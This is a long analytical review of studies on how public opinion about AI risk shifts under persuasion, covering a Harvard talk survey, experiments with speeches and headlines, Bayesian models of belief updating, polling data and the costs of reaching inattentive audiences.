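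The fall is less regular than the averages suggest. Groups of 15 and 31 people are too small to distinguish a 12-point shift from a 10-point shift. A smaller share of the "moderate amount" group than of the "a little" group raised their estimates, but those who did raised them by more on average (over 25 points, compared with about 20). Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, and a drop of about 20 points each would be enough to produce the experts' average. The clearest break is between people who had heard a moderate amount or less and people who had heard a great deal.

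Only one attendee had heard nothing about AI risk, though such people are common in the country as a whole. The Harvard figures may therefore show only the second half of a pattern in which persuasion first rises with awareness and then falls.

Their absence matters because attendance was voluntary, so the make-up of the audience partly reflects who receives such arguments in the first place. Multiplying each group's size by its average shift shows that most of the overall rise came from the middle of the scale. People who had heard a moderate amount contributed about 310 points, those who had heard a little contributed 180, and those who had heard a great deal contributed 96. Experts lowered the total by 40.

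This pattern is consistent with a persuadable middle, but it may only mean that the middle group was large and fairly open. To test this properly, we would need to know how many people at each level could have come. Suppose the invitations had reached 3,000 people who had heard a little, 1,000 who had heard a moderate amount and 300 who had heard a great deal. Per person invited, the event would have shifted estimates by 0.06 points in the first group, 0.31 in the second and 0.32 in the third. These invented numbers give no peak in the middle, but some others would.

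### Rival explanations for the Harvard result

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so the arguments may not have caused all of the shift. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a series of small polls from 2024 that show how much the lack of a control can matter. About 570 Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rise was 1.3 points. One of the "arguments" was only a claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but readers rated it the third most compelling, and overall its results looked much like those of the others.

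People evidently change their numbers for many reasons when asked twice. But at Harvard, 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer raised it, which is too lopsided to be random variation. Politeness is harder to rule out. After an hour with Soares, people may have felt pressure to sound worried, and newcomers may have felt it most, though the survey's anonymity should have reduced it.

The timing of the familiarity question is a more serious problem. An attendee who learned a great deal from Soares may have decided afterward that they had heard only "a little" before. That would place the most impressed people in the low-familiarity group and produce a falling pattern even if familiarity had no effect. There is some evidence that reading about a subject can make people feel less informed about it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental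 Sustainability*, gave Americans short texts about AI's effects on the environment. Whichever text they read, people then rated themselves about four or five points out of 100 less informed about the subject than the control group did. This effect may have been weaker at Harvard, where attendees were asked about their past familiarity rather than their present knowledge.

The newcomers in the audience were also unusual. They arrived with estimates of the risk similar to everyone else's, and the audience average was about 50 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the average answer to a similar question was 16 percent. The newcomers had heard little about AI risk, but they already considered it about as likely as not and spent an evening hearing more about it. Their responses are a poor guide to how someone like Dennis, who skips the news, would respond.

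Well-read attendees and newcomers started with similar estimates, so a lack of room to move up the scale can't explain why the well-read attendees shifted less.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts shifted less because they were better able to engage with the counterarguments. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing, a point that may have meant more to people who knew how such models work. That would be roughly the kind of resistance Zaller had in mind, though without the party cues. But three-quarters of the people who had heard a great deal did not change their answer at all, and many of them may have heard nothing new in a 13-minute summary of the book, especially if they had already read it.

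A campaign could persuade well-read people with a new argument if they are only tired of familiar ones, but if they resist persuasion, even better arguments may not work. Researchers could test this by giving them an argument they have never seen and checking whether it changes their minds. Newcomers may instead have moved because they were unsure, regardless of how much they knew, since their confidence in their answers also rose the most.

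### A speech about jobs

The Harvard audience was too small and unusual to settle much. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger experiment, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. It also looked for differences by AI knowledge, although its messages were about jobs rather than extinction.

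The study began with a short quiz that offered money for a correct answer. One question asked whether systems such as ChatGPT predict patterns, replicate how the human brain works, or follow an elaborate set of predefined rules. Only 24 percent correctly chose pattern prediction. Blind guessing would have given about 33 percent, so many people had the wrong idea rather than no idea. Still, one question about mechanisms is weak evidence of whether someone has heard the case for AI risk. A person who wrongly thinks that chatbots copy the brain might find a warning about them easier to believe.

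Battiston and colleagues then randomly assigned people to read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician, or no speech. The optimistic speech said AI and automation would create jobs and promised to promote them. The pessimistic speech said they would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the effects uncertain and promised some of both. People said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three online petitions that matched the speeches. Among those who read no speech, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition.

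| Speech | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear effect |

The pessimistic speech persuaded some people that government should act but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. Only about 3 percent of the sample signed one on the website.

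Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in these effects between people who knew little about AI and people who knew more. This is only weak evidence that the two groups shifted equally, because the comparison is imprecise. With about two-thirds of the sample in the low-knowledge group, the margin of error on the difference is about five points, and the largest effect in the table is only 6.7. The speech could have worked much better on one group than on the other without the experiment detecting it.

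Their appendix reports petition results separately for the low-knowledge group, which allows a rough check. The optimistic speech lowered willingness to sign by 1.6 points in that group and by 3.0 points in the whole sample, so the drop among people who knew more must have been between five and six points. This suggests that knowledgeable people shifted more, the opposite of the Harvard pattern, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Comparing only two groups also can't show whether people with moderate knowledge shift most.

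People's existing beliefs about AI made a clearer difference, and people shifted most when a speech contradicted those beliefs. Before the speeches, everyone described in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic. The balanced and pessimistic speeches raised concern about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic.

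This is compatible with Zaller's expectation that people reject messages that clash with their predispositions, because a prior opinion about AI is not a predisposition in his sense. It is closer to a stock of considerations, and a speech predicting mass unemployment adds little to the stock of a pessimist who already expects it. Political ideology is a better stand-in for predisposition, and Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by ideology.

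Coppock would expect that result, and Zaller might too, because the speeches contained hardly any partisan cues. The politician was fictional and had no party, and 84 percent of respondents said the survey did not seem politically oriented. Nothing in the text helped people who were still deciding between left-wing and right-wing views of AI. After the 2026 campaign, the same pessimistic speech might sound like a Democrat's, and repeating the experiment could show whether attentive Republicans now reject it.

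### What happened to careless readers

This experiment also shows how much work it takes to equalize reception. After reading a speech, respondents had to answer every question about its content correctly before they could continue, and they could reread the speech as often as they liked. About 59 percent made no mistakes.

When Battiston and colleagues dropped the people who made the most mistakes, the effects generally grew. The pessimistic speech now raised demand for intervention by 8.9 points instead of 6.7, and the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness to sign a petition by more than six points, about twice as much as before. People who understood the message better may have accepted it more, but dropping careless readers could also create a difference between the treated and control groups by itself. The control group read no speech, so people were dropped only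 from the treated groups.

Of those who reached the questions, 9 percent dropped out there, and they were more often young, less educated, poorer or out of work. These are probably the people least likely to receive the message in ordinary life. An experimenter can require participants to read the message but can't stop them from leaving, and those who leave are concentrated at the low end of the political awareness scale.

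When Battiston and colleagues interviewed 2,991 of the respondents again in December and January, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or in which policies they preferred. Much had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. Under the receive-accept model, a shift that disappears within two months may mean that the speech made a consideration easier to recall for a while but did not add a lasting one.

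### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how people respond to warnings about extinction. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

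The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A quarter of a point is about 6 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which is proportionally smaller and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does.

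Their article gives averages for each experimental group and does not compare people who knew a lot about AI with people who knew little. The averages still give a sense of scale. If five headlines shift the whole sample by a quarter of a point, a researcher looking for a peak has to detect differences between awareness groups that are probably smaller.

Headlines are also closer to ordinary life than a lecture, but participants saw five in a row on one theme. Marta sees such headlines mixed in with sport and weather, and she can scroll past them.

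The only hint of a peak comes from an older study. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants, who saw a news article or video about AI risk. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The rise was about three points larger among people with a bachelor's degree than among people with other levels of education. This is consistent with a persuadable middle, since a bachelor's degree falls between high school and a master's or doctorate.

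This is weak evidence, though. The comparison puts people with less education and people with more into one group, so the shift could have been small for only one of the two. The Observatory also compared people by age, gender, country and field of work, and with that many comparisons, some differences will look meaningful by chance. There was no control group, and education is at best a rough substitute for either kind of awareness.

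Several researchers have measured how people react to short messages, but not who changed their mind. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Respondents found messages about jobs most compelling and messages about extinction least compelling. Extinction ranked last or second to last among six themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction.

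That may be good advice for mobilizing people, but a ranking cannot show that the lowest-ranked message fails to persuade, because one message has to come last even if all of them persuade. Someone who cares more about their children's safety than about extinction will rank the message about children higher, even if they learned more from the one about extinction. In the AI Impacts polls, how compelling people found an argument was only loosely related to whether it raised their estimates, as the success of the music argument suggests.

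The way researchers measure change also affects the result. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 percent of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI Impacts, which compared two numerical estimates, found an increase for only 20 percent. The explainer may have been more persuasive than the arguments in the AI Impacts polls, but part of the gap probably comes from the different measures. A campaign that compared the two figures directly could misjudge which text to use.

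### Experts who have not heard the arguments

Many people who build AI for a living have not heard the arguments about its risks, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field surveyed 111 researchers and engineers on how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

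Respondents who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Field infers that some experts are skeptical because they have never encountered the arguments.

In the model's terms, that would be a failure of reception among people with very high AI awareness, and telling skeptical experts about the arguments should change their minds. But the causation may run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about its risks. Some of the correlation may also come from the professional safety researchers who made up about a tenth of the sample, because their knowledge and concern were both high. Most of them came from a single fellowship program.

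Field tested the idea by asking each person to read one of four short texts. Three were an account of the problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; a vivid near-future scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner; and an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a computer scientist. The fourth, a news article that did not mention existential risk, served as a baseline. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts did not clearly differ in their effects.

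These results are only weak evidence against Field's explanation. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Field also did not report whether people who knew little about AI safety shifted more than people who knew a lot, the comparison that would test the explanation. The results rule out only that a few minutes of reading converts large numbers of experts.

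The written comments suggest that at least some experts resisted. Asked what was problematic about the text, one answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected that the text extended past trends into the future without good reason. They drew on their training for these objections and needed no party cue. The Harvard experts may have drawn on similar knowledge. If so, AI awareness can increase resistance as well as reception, and linking reception to AI awareness and resistance to political awareness oversimplifies.

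### Why these experiments cannot find the peak

In one of these studies, people with more familiarity shifted less. Another found no clear relation between knowledge and the shift, and the rest either don't report the relation or rely on a doubtful proxy. Even a perfect experiment of the same kind would leave the main question open. Battiston and colleagues made people reread a speech until they understood it, and Field showed the text to everyone who continued. Both designs removed most of the differences in reception that would make persuasion rise with awareness before it falls.

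An experiment could still find a peak if the message was too hard for inattentive people to understand. That peak would reflect only comprehension. The experiment would miss people who never open an article about AI, who likely outnumber those who read one and don't understand it.

Researchers could keep reception in the experiment by randomly assigning the offer of a message rather than the message itself. They would measure awareness some weeks earlier, among unrelated questions, so that the message could not affect the answers. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) did something similar but more limited in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. They asked 1,491 Americans to rate their awareness of new developments on a five-point scale before showing them any news. Their participants came from a standing panel that represents the adult population. Such a panel would suit this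 experiment well because its members answer many surveys over the years, so researchers could take political knowledge, party loyalty and earlier opinions from different surveys.

The researchers would then randomly assign the panel members to three groups. The first group would get a page of news with nothing about AI risk. The second would get the same page plus a warning about AI, which they could open or ignore. The third would have to read the warning. The researchers would record who opened it and who could answer a simple question about its content. A few days later, they would ask everyone about AI in a survey that appeared to be unrelated.

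The second group would show how many people at each level of awareness receive the message when they are free to ignore it. Comparing the second group with the first would give the effect of the offer, which combines reception and acceptance:

effect of the offer = share who read it × effect on those readers

Dividing the effect of the offer by the share who read the warning gives the effect on willing readers. The third group then makes it possible to work out how the warning would affect people who would normally ignore it:

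effect on ignorers = (effect of required reading − effect of the offer) / (1 − share who read it)

The figures below are invented to show how the results might look. Effects are in percentage points.

| Political awareness | Read it when free to ignore it | Effect of the offer | Effect on willing readers | Effect of required reading | Effect on ignorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 10% | 1.5 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
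| Middle third | 40% | 5.0 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Highest third | 80% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An experimenter who used only required reading would find that the effect fell steadily as awareness rose, from 12 points to 3, and would recommend talking to the least aware. When people are merely offered the warning, the effect is largest in the middle third, because so few people in the lowest third read it. Both findings would be correct, but the first would suit a campaign that could make people listen, perhaps by paying them, and the second one that buys advertisements.

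The last column shows whether people who avoid the news would accept a warning if it reached them. In this example, news avoiders in the middle third respond about half as strongly as willing readers do.

The researchers would need to do the whole calculation separately for people predisposed to favor the warning and people predisposed to oppose it, since pooling the groups could hide a peak among opponents. They should also say in advance where on the scale they expect the peak.

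Dividing by the share of readers assumes that offering people the warning changes their opinions only by getting them to read it. If the headline says that AI could kill everyone, people can absorb the message without opening the article, and the calculation will exaggerate the effect on readers. One remedy is to give everyone the same vague headline, such as "What scientists argued about this week," and randomly decide whether people who open it see a warning about AI or an article about something else. Comparing only the people who opened it then isolates the effect of the article. But fewer worried people, and perhaps fewer of those who dislike the subject, would recognize a warning about AI from the headline, so the mix of people who opened it would be less realistic.

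The greater obstacle is sample size. In the invented results, the offer moves the middle third by 5.0 points and the highest third by 2.4. If about half the public would call AI a serious threat without any message, researchers would need about 11,600 people for each combination of awareness and offer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that 2.6-point difference. That comes to roughly 70,000 people across the first two groups alone, more than six times as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed. Analyzing opponents separately would require still more.

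The vague headline would reduce the number to about 42,000, because people who ignore the item no longer add noise to the comparison. Asking the same question about AI before the experiment could cut either figure by about half, if people's earlier answers predict their later ones reasonably well. Researchers could also repeat the offer over several weeks, with different articles each time, to produce larger effects, which take fewer people to detect. But repetition makes the message more intense, which should move the peak toward less aware people, so the experiment would have to report how opinions changed after each offer as well as at the end.

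## Are unsure people easier to persuade than uninformed people?

The newcomers at the Harvard talk may have raised their estimates of AI risk because they knew little about the arguments, or because they were unsure of their opinions. Knowledge and certainty often go together, but people can have one without the other.

| | Unsure of their opinion | Sure of their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Knows little about AI | A retired cook who ticks "very worried" but is more or less guessing | A landlord who has read one headline and has no doubt that the danger is hype |
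| Knows a lot about AI | A hospital statistician who has followed the debate for years and still revises her estimate every few months | A congressional aide who has read both sides and settled on moderate caution |

A quiz about AI would put the landlord in the same group as the cook, though he may be as hard to persuade as the aide. The statistician would get a top score but may still be open to a good argument.

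Certainty is one part of attitude strength, along with how stable and resistant to change an opinion is. Researchers often measure something close to certainty instead. *Diversity in people's reluctance to use medical artificial intelligence* covers both what people know about medical AI and how much they think they know, but someone could admit to having read almost nothing about it and still have no doubts about their opinion. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people rated how predictable AI's consequences are for society, but someone could be quite certain that those consequences are very unpredictable.

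### What Bayes' rule implies

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, apply it to voters. If a bell curve describes both the old opinion and the reliability of the message, the new opinion is a weighted average of the two:

new opinion = old opinion + w × (message − old opinion)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + message variance)

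The prior is the opinion a person holds before receiving the message. Its standard deviation measures how unsure the person is, and its variance is the square of the standard deviation. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the right figure is between 10 and 30 percent.

Suppose three people start at 20 percent and read a message that points to 60 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. They differ only in how sure they are. The last column shows where they end up after a second, independent message of the same kind.

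| Standard deviation of old opinion | w | New opinion | After a second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 400 / 800 = 0.50 | 40% | 47% |
| 10 points | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 28% | 33% |
| 5 points | 25 / 425 = 0.06 | about 22% | 24% |

The least sure person moves 20 points and the surest about two. Knowledge does not appear in the formula, so it affects the result only if it makes people surer. The advantage of targeting unsure people also shrinks quickly. The second message moves the least sure person about seven points and the next person about five, because the first has already made the least sure person much surer.

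These figures are rough, since a bell curve centered on 20 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points gives a one-in-six chance of a risk below zero. A more serious problem is that, under the formula, every message makes people surer, whatever its content. Someone who read ten alarming articles and ten reassuring ones would become very confident of a figure in between. The statistician has done roughly that and is still unsure, which fits the formula only if she considers most of what she reads unreliable.

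Unsure people seem to move more in practice, though the formula doesn't quite explain why. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed university participants grids of 100 black and white squares, for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen square was white, then saw the result of an imperfect test of its color. After the short look, they were less confident in their estimates and gave the test more weight. But the test concerned only the chosen square, so by Bayes' rule someone who guesses that 40 squares are white should respond to it exactly as someone who has counted 40 does.

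The longer look gave people both more knowledge and more confidence, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. Everyone did the short looks first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

People also tend to revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Hill found in *Learning Together Slowly* that people learning about political facts moved about 73 percent as far as the rule prescribes, with a modest bias. At that rate, the least sure person in the example would end up at about 35 percent instead of 40.

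### Distrust, motivated rejection and inattention

The example above assumes that everyone trusts the message equally. The formula can represent distrust as a larger message variance. If the least sure person distrusts the source enough to double the message's standard deviation to 40 points, w falls to 0.20 and their new opinion is 28 percent. The person with a standard deviation of 10 points reached the same opinion while trusting the source fully. A pollster who saw only the two shifts would not know that one person doubted the source and the other was surer of their original opinion.

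People may also reject a message because they dislike its conclusion. Gerber and Green represent this by shrinking unwelcome evidence before it enters the formula. Someone who would rather not worry might treat a message pointing to 60 percent as if it pointed to 40, and so stop at 30. They don't count distrust as bias in itself, since a Democrat may reasonably find a report of a Democratic scandal less credible than a Republican does. Their test for bias is whether people who were equally unsure and found the source equally credible beforehand respond equally. Colin might be biased in this sense, or he might just distrust the researchers who signed the warning.

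Inattention matters most when comparing unsure and uninformed people, because the formula applies only to people who have received the message. Suppose 10 percent of an inattentive group and 90 percent of an attentive group read it. If the standard deviation is 20 points for the inattentive people and 10 for the attentive people, opinion shifts by an average of 2 points in the inattentive group and about 7 in the attentive one. The inattentive people who read the message are much easier to persuade, but too few of them read it to make up the difference.

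### How firm are opinions about AI?

The best-known series on how Americans feel about AI comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). It tracks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
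|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question used a longer description of AI, but the wording was the same from 2022 on. Concern rose by 14 points in about eight months and has hardly changed in the three years since. Opinions must have been fairly easy to change in late 2022. They may have become harder to change since, or people may still be changing their minds in both directions at about the same rate.

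Some of the 37 percent who chose "equally concerned and excited" probably had no opinion rather than mixed feelings, because the question had no "not sure" option and only 1 percent gave no answer. In the same survey, the Pew Research Center offered "not sure" on a question about whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs, and 14 percent chose it. That month, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters a similar question about excitement and concern, with both a neutral option and a "not sure" option. In that poll, 19 percent were "totally neutral" and 6 percent were not sure.

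The share of "not sure" answers also depends on the options offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 14 percent were unsure when choosing between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, compared with 20 percent when choosing between no regulation and a ban on more powerful AI. Some of the additional 6 percent may have been sure that they disliked both options.

People with firm opinions can still answer differently when a poll question's wording changes. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent of voters would ban local data centers if the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would if the alternative included safety requirements and other guardrails. Someone who consistently prefers regulated data centers to none, and none to unregulated ones, would support the ban in the first case and oppose it in the second. The poll also found large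 majorities for standards over either a ban or no regulation, and for a ban over no regulation. People who rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would answer this way.

Comparing questions about nearly the same proposal is a better test. Support for a formal review of AI models before release was 65 percent when people could support or oppose it. It was only slightly higher, at 68 percent, when the question compared the review to the one for new drugs and offered a light-touch approach as the alternative. But support for mandatory safety testing before release was 71 percent, compared with 59 percent for national-security testing by the federal government, and it is unclear how much of that gap comes from the policies and how much from the wording. Majority support for oversight looks fairly secure, though the poll used an online panel that anyone could join.

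People's numerical estimates of the risk seem much less firm. AI Impacts found that people gave substantially lower probabilities when they pressed a button for a range than when they used a slider or typed a number. Two of the buttons covered probabilities of 5 percent or less, which may have made low answers seem more normal. People whose estimates depend on the answer format probably aren't very sure of them. In the first of AI Impacts' small polls, which presented each argument for AI risk with counterarguments, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose on average.

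People may also have different things in mind when they answer the same question. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 American adults in October 2025, half of whom agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about when they answered. Among people who considered only effects on individuals, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who considered effects on society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

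This resembles Zaller's account of survey answers, in which people answer based on whichever considerations come to mind. It doesn't prove that thinking about society made people more negative about AI, because people may have thought of society's problems because they already disliked AI. If thinking about society did make them more negative, a message about job losses could change many answers without changing what anyone believes about the usefulness of chatbots.

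Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to find out how often individuals change their opinions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on public opinion about AI. In the Annenberg panel, people's answers about how much they had heard of AI were unstable, but that question measures awareness rather than opinion. *AI Trends Wave5 Survey*, a questionnaire for the fifth of six surveys of the same people, includes questions on AI knowledge. A panel like that could show whether people who know little change their answers more often.

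*The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) analyzed the answers of 418 Florida voters who were asked in early 1999, and again about four months later, whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. A quarter gave a different answer the second time, including 41 who switched sides. Most people have thought far less about AI than about abortion, so their answers about AI are probably no more stable.

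### Ambivalence, indifference and ignorance

Three people could choose "equally concerned and excited" for different reasons. A radiologist is ambivalent, with strong feelings on both sides, because she has seen AI catch tumors she missed and report others that did not exist. A roofer knows roughly what the debate is about but is indifferent. A widower doesn't understand the question and picks the middle answer to get past it. On separate ten-point scales for concern and excitement, the radiologist might answer eight on both, the roofer might answer one on both, and the widower might leave both blank.

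Ambivalence is different from being unsure. Luttrell and colleagues found a modest negative correlation, −0.34, between having mixed feelings about abortion and thinking one's views were "absolutely correct". Among voters with relatively unmixed feelings, each additional point of certainty on a five-point scale went with about 30 percent lower odds of changing their answer. Among voters with more mixed feelings, certainty had no clear relation to whether they changed their answer. A radiologist may be certain that AI is both valuable and dangerous, and still give a different answer depending on what happened at work that morning.

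Nobody tried to persuade these voters, so their changes show instability rather than openness to a particular message. Still, the result suggests that a campaign can't identify firm opinions just by asking people how sure they are. A warning might remind the radiologist of her concerns for a day without adding to what she knows, whereas the widower could learn something lasting from it if he ever saw it.

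People can also hold an extreme belief about an issue and remain indifferent to it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent considered it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, so about 2 percent did both. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue.

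"Don't care" may be too strong, because someone struggling to pay rent has a good reason to rank AI third. Some of the 27 percent may also have been guessing, like the cook. But even if a campaign persuaded more people to say that extinction is likely, they would not necessarily care more about AI.

### Has anyone measured knowledge and certainty together?

No AI experiment appears to have reported how persuasion varies with prior certainty and knowledge together. Battiston and colleagues came close, using a language model to classify how certain people sounded when they described AI's effects on jobs. They rated 36 percent of the answers as low, 35 percent as medium and 29 percent as high. Pessimists sounded most certain, with 54 percent rated high, compared with 40 percent of optimists and 21 percent of people with balanced views.

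This measure mostly separates people with a view from people without one. More than four-fifths of the low-certainty group had answered "don't know" or something unclassifiable. Only 756 people, about 7 percent of the sample, expressed a view but sounded unsure of it. A language model may also misclassify blunt writers as confident. Battiston and colleagues did not report whether their speeches affected confident and unsure people differently.

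The speeches lowered willingness to sign a petition mainly among people without a clear view. But the optimistic speech reduced demand for government intervention only among pessimists, who had a view and usually sounded sure of it. If being unsure were all that mattered, people without a clear view would have changed their answers most on both questions. They may have had too little interest in the subject to form a new opinion about policy, even though they were easily put off signing a petition.

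Kestin and Soares asked the Harvard audience about both their confidence and their familiarity with the arguments, but broke down the shifts in estimated risk only by familiarity. They could check whether unsure people shifted more than confident people who were equally familiar with the arguments, although 89 people are too few for a reliable answer. Only 17 percent of the audience were very or completely confident before the talk.

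Until someone reports both knowledge and certainty, an apparent effect of knowledge may be an effect of certainty. Suppose a message moves unsure people by 10 points and sure people by 2, whatever they know. If 70 percent of uninformed people and 30 percent of informed people are unsure, the message will move the uninformed group by 7.6 points on average and the informed group by 4.4. A researcher who measured only knowledge would conclude that it makes people harder to persuade, though in this example informed and uninformed people who are equally sure respond the same way.

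The mistake would matter outside the experiment, where informed people are more likely to see the message. If the attentive group in the earlier example were as unsure as the inattentive one, its average shift would be 18 points instead of about 7.

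## Can campaigns find and reach the people most open to persuasion?

A campaign that knew exactly who was unsure about AI risk would still have to get its message to them. What it gains from any group is a product of three numbers:

gain = number of people × share reached × average shift among those reached

We can roughly estimate the last number from Kestin and Soares's survey of a Harvard audience if we treat people who had heard a little, a moderate amount and a great deal about AI risk as having low, middle and high familiarity. The reach figures in the table are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often each group comes across the case for AI risk.

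| Prior familiarity | Shift if reached | Assumed reach of ordinary news | Average gain | Assumed reach with paid outreach to the low group | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 points | 10% | 1.2 | 60% | 7.2 |
| Middle | 10 points | 40% | 4.0 | 40% | 4.0 |
| High | 3 points | 80% | 2.4 | 80% | 2.4 |

With ordinary news alone, the middle group shifts the most on average, although people in the low group shift the most when a message reaches them. Once outreach reaches more than a third of the low group, its average shift becomes the largest. The invented example of an intense campaign showed the same pattern. Even without paid outreach, the low group would contribute more total change than the middle group if it were more than 3.3 times as large.

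A campaign should count only the effect it adds beyond that of the news. Raising reach in the low group from 10 to 60 percent adds 6.0 points, the same as reaching everyone left in the middle group. The gain per newly reached person is 12 points in the low group and 10 in the middle, so if people in the low group cost over 20 percent more to reach, the campaign gains more per dollar from the middle group until it has reached everyone there.

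That margin is too small to base a plan on. The 12-point figure comes from 15 people who chose to spend an evening hearing about AI risk. If people who have to be sought out shift only half as far, paid outreach raises the low group's average gain to 4.2 points instead of 7.2, and reaching one more person in that group produces a smaller gain than reaching one in the middle group.

### The price of attention

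Reaching inattentive people is difficult even when the message is free to read. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies Zaller's two steps to whether chatbots could sway elections. The researchers randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch an unrelated video, watch a teacher argue for three minutes that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state college tuition, or discuss the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 points.

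The researchers then tried to get people to talk to the chatbot outside the survey, using advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (less than 1 percent) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. A campaign therefore can't reach 60 percent of people with a message they have to opt into, unless it pays them far more than a dollar.

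Advertisements that viewers cannot skip reach many more people, but viewers absorb less of the message. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what percentage of the effect in a survey, where people are told to pay attention, such an advertisement would have. The median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. They used the lowest, 1 percent. At five cents a view and an effect of 0.05 percentage points, persuading one voter costs $100, compared with $48 to $74 for the chatbot.

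With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also uneven, because it assumes the chatbot works as well on the public as it did on survey participants. Applying the median discount to the table above would cut the gain from paid outreach from 7.2 points to about 1.0. News coverage needs a separate discount because people skim it.

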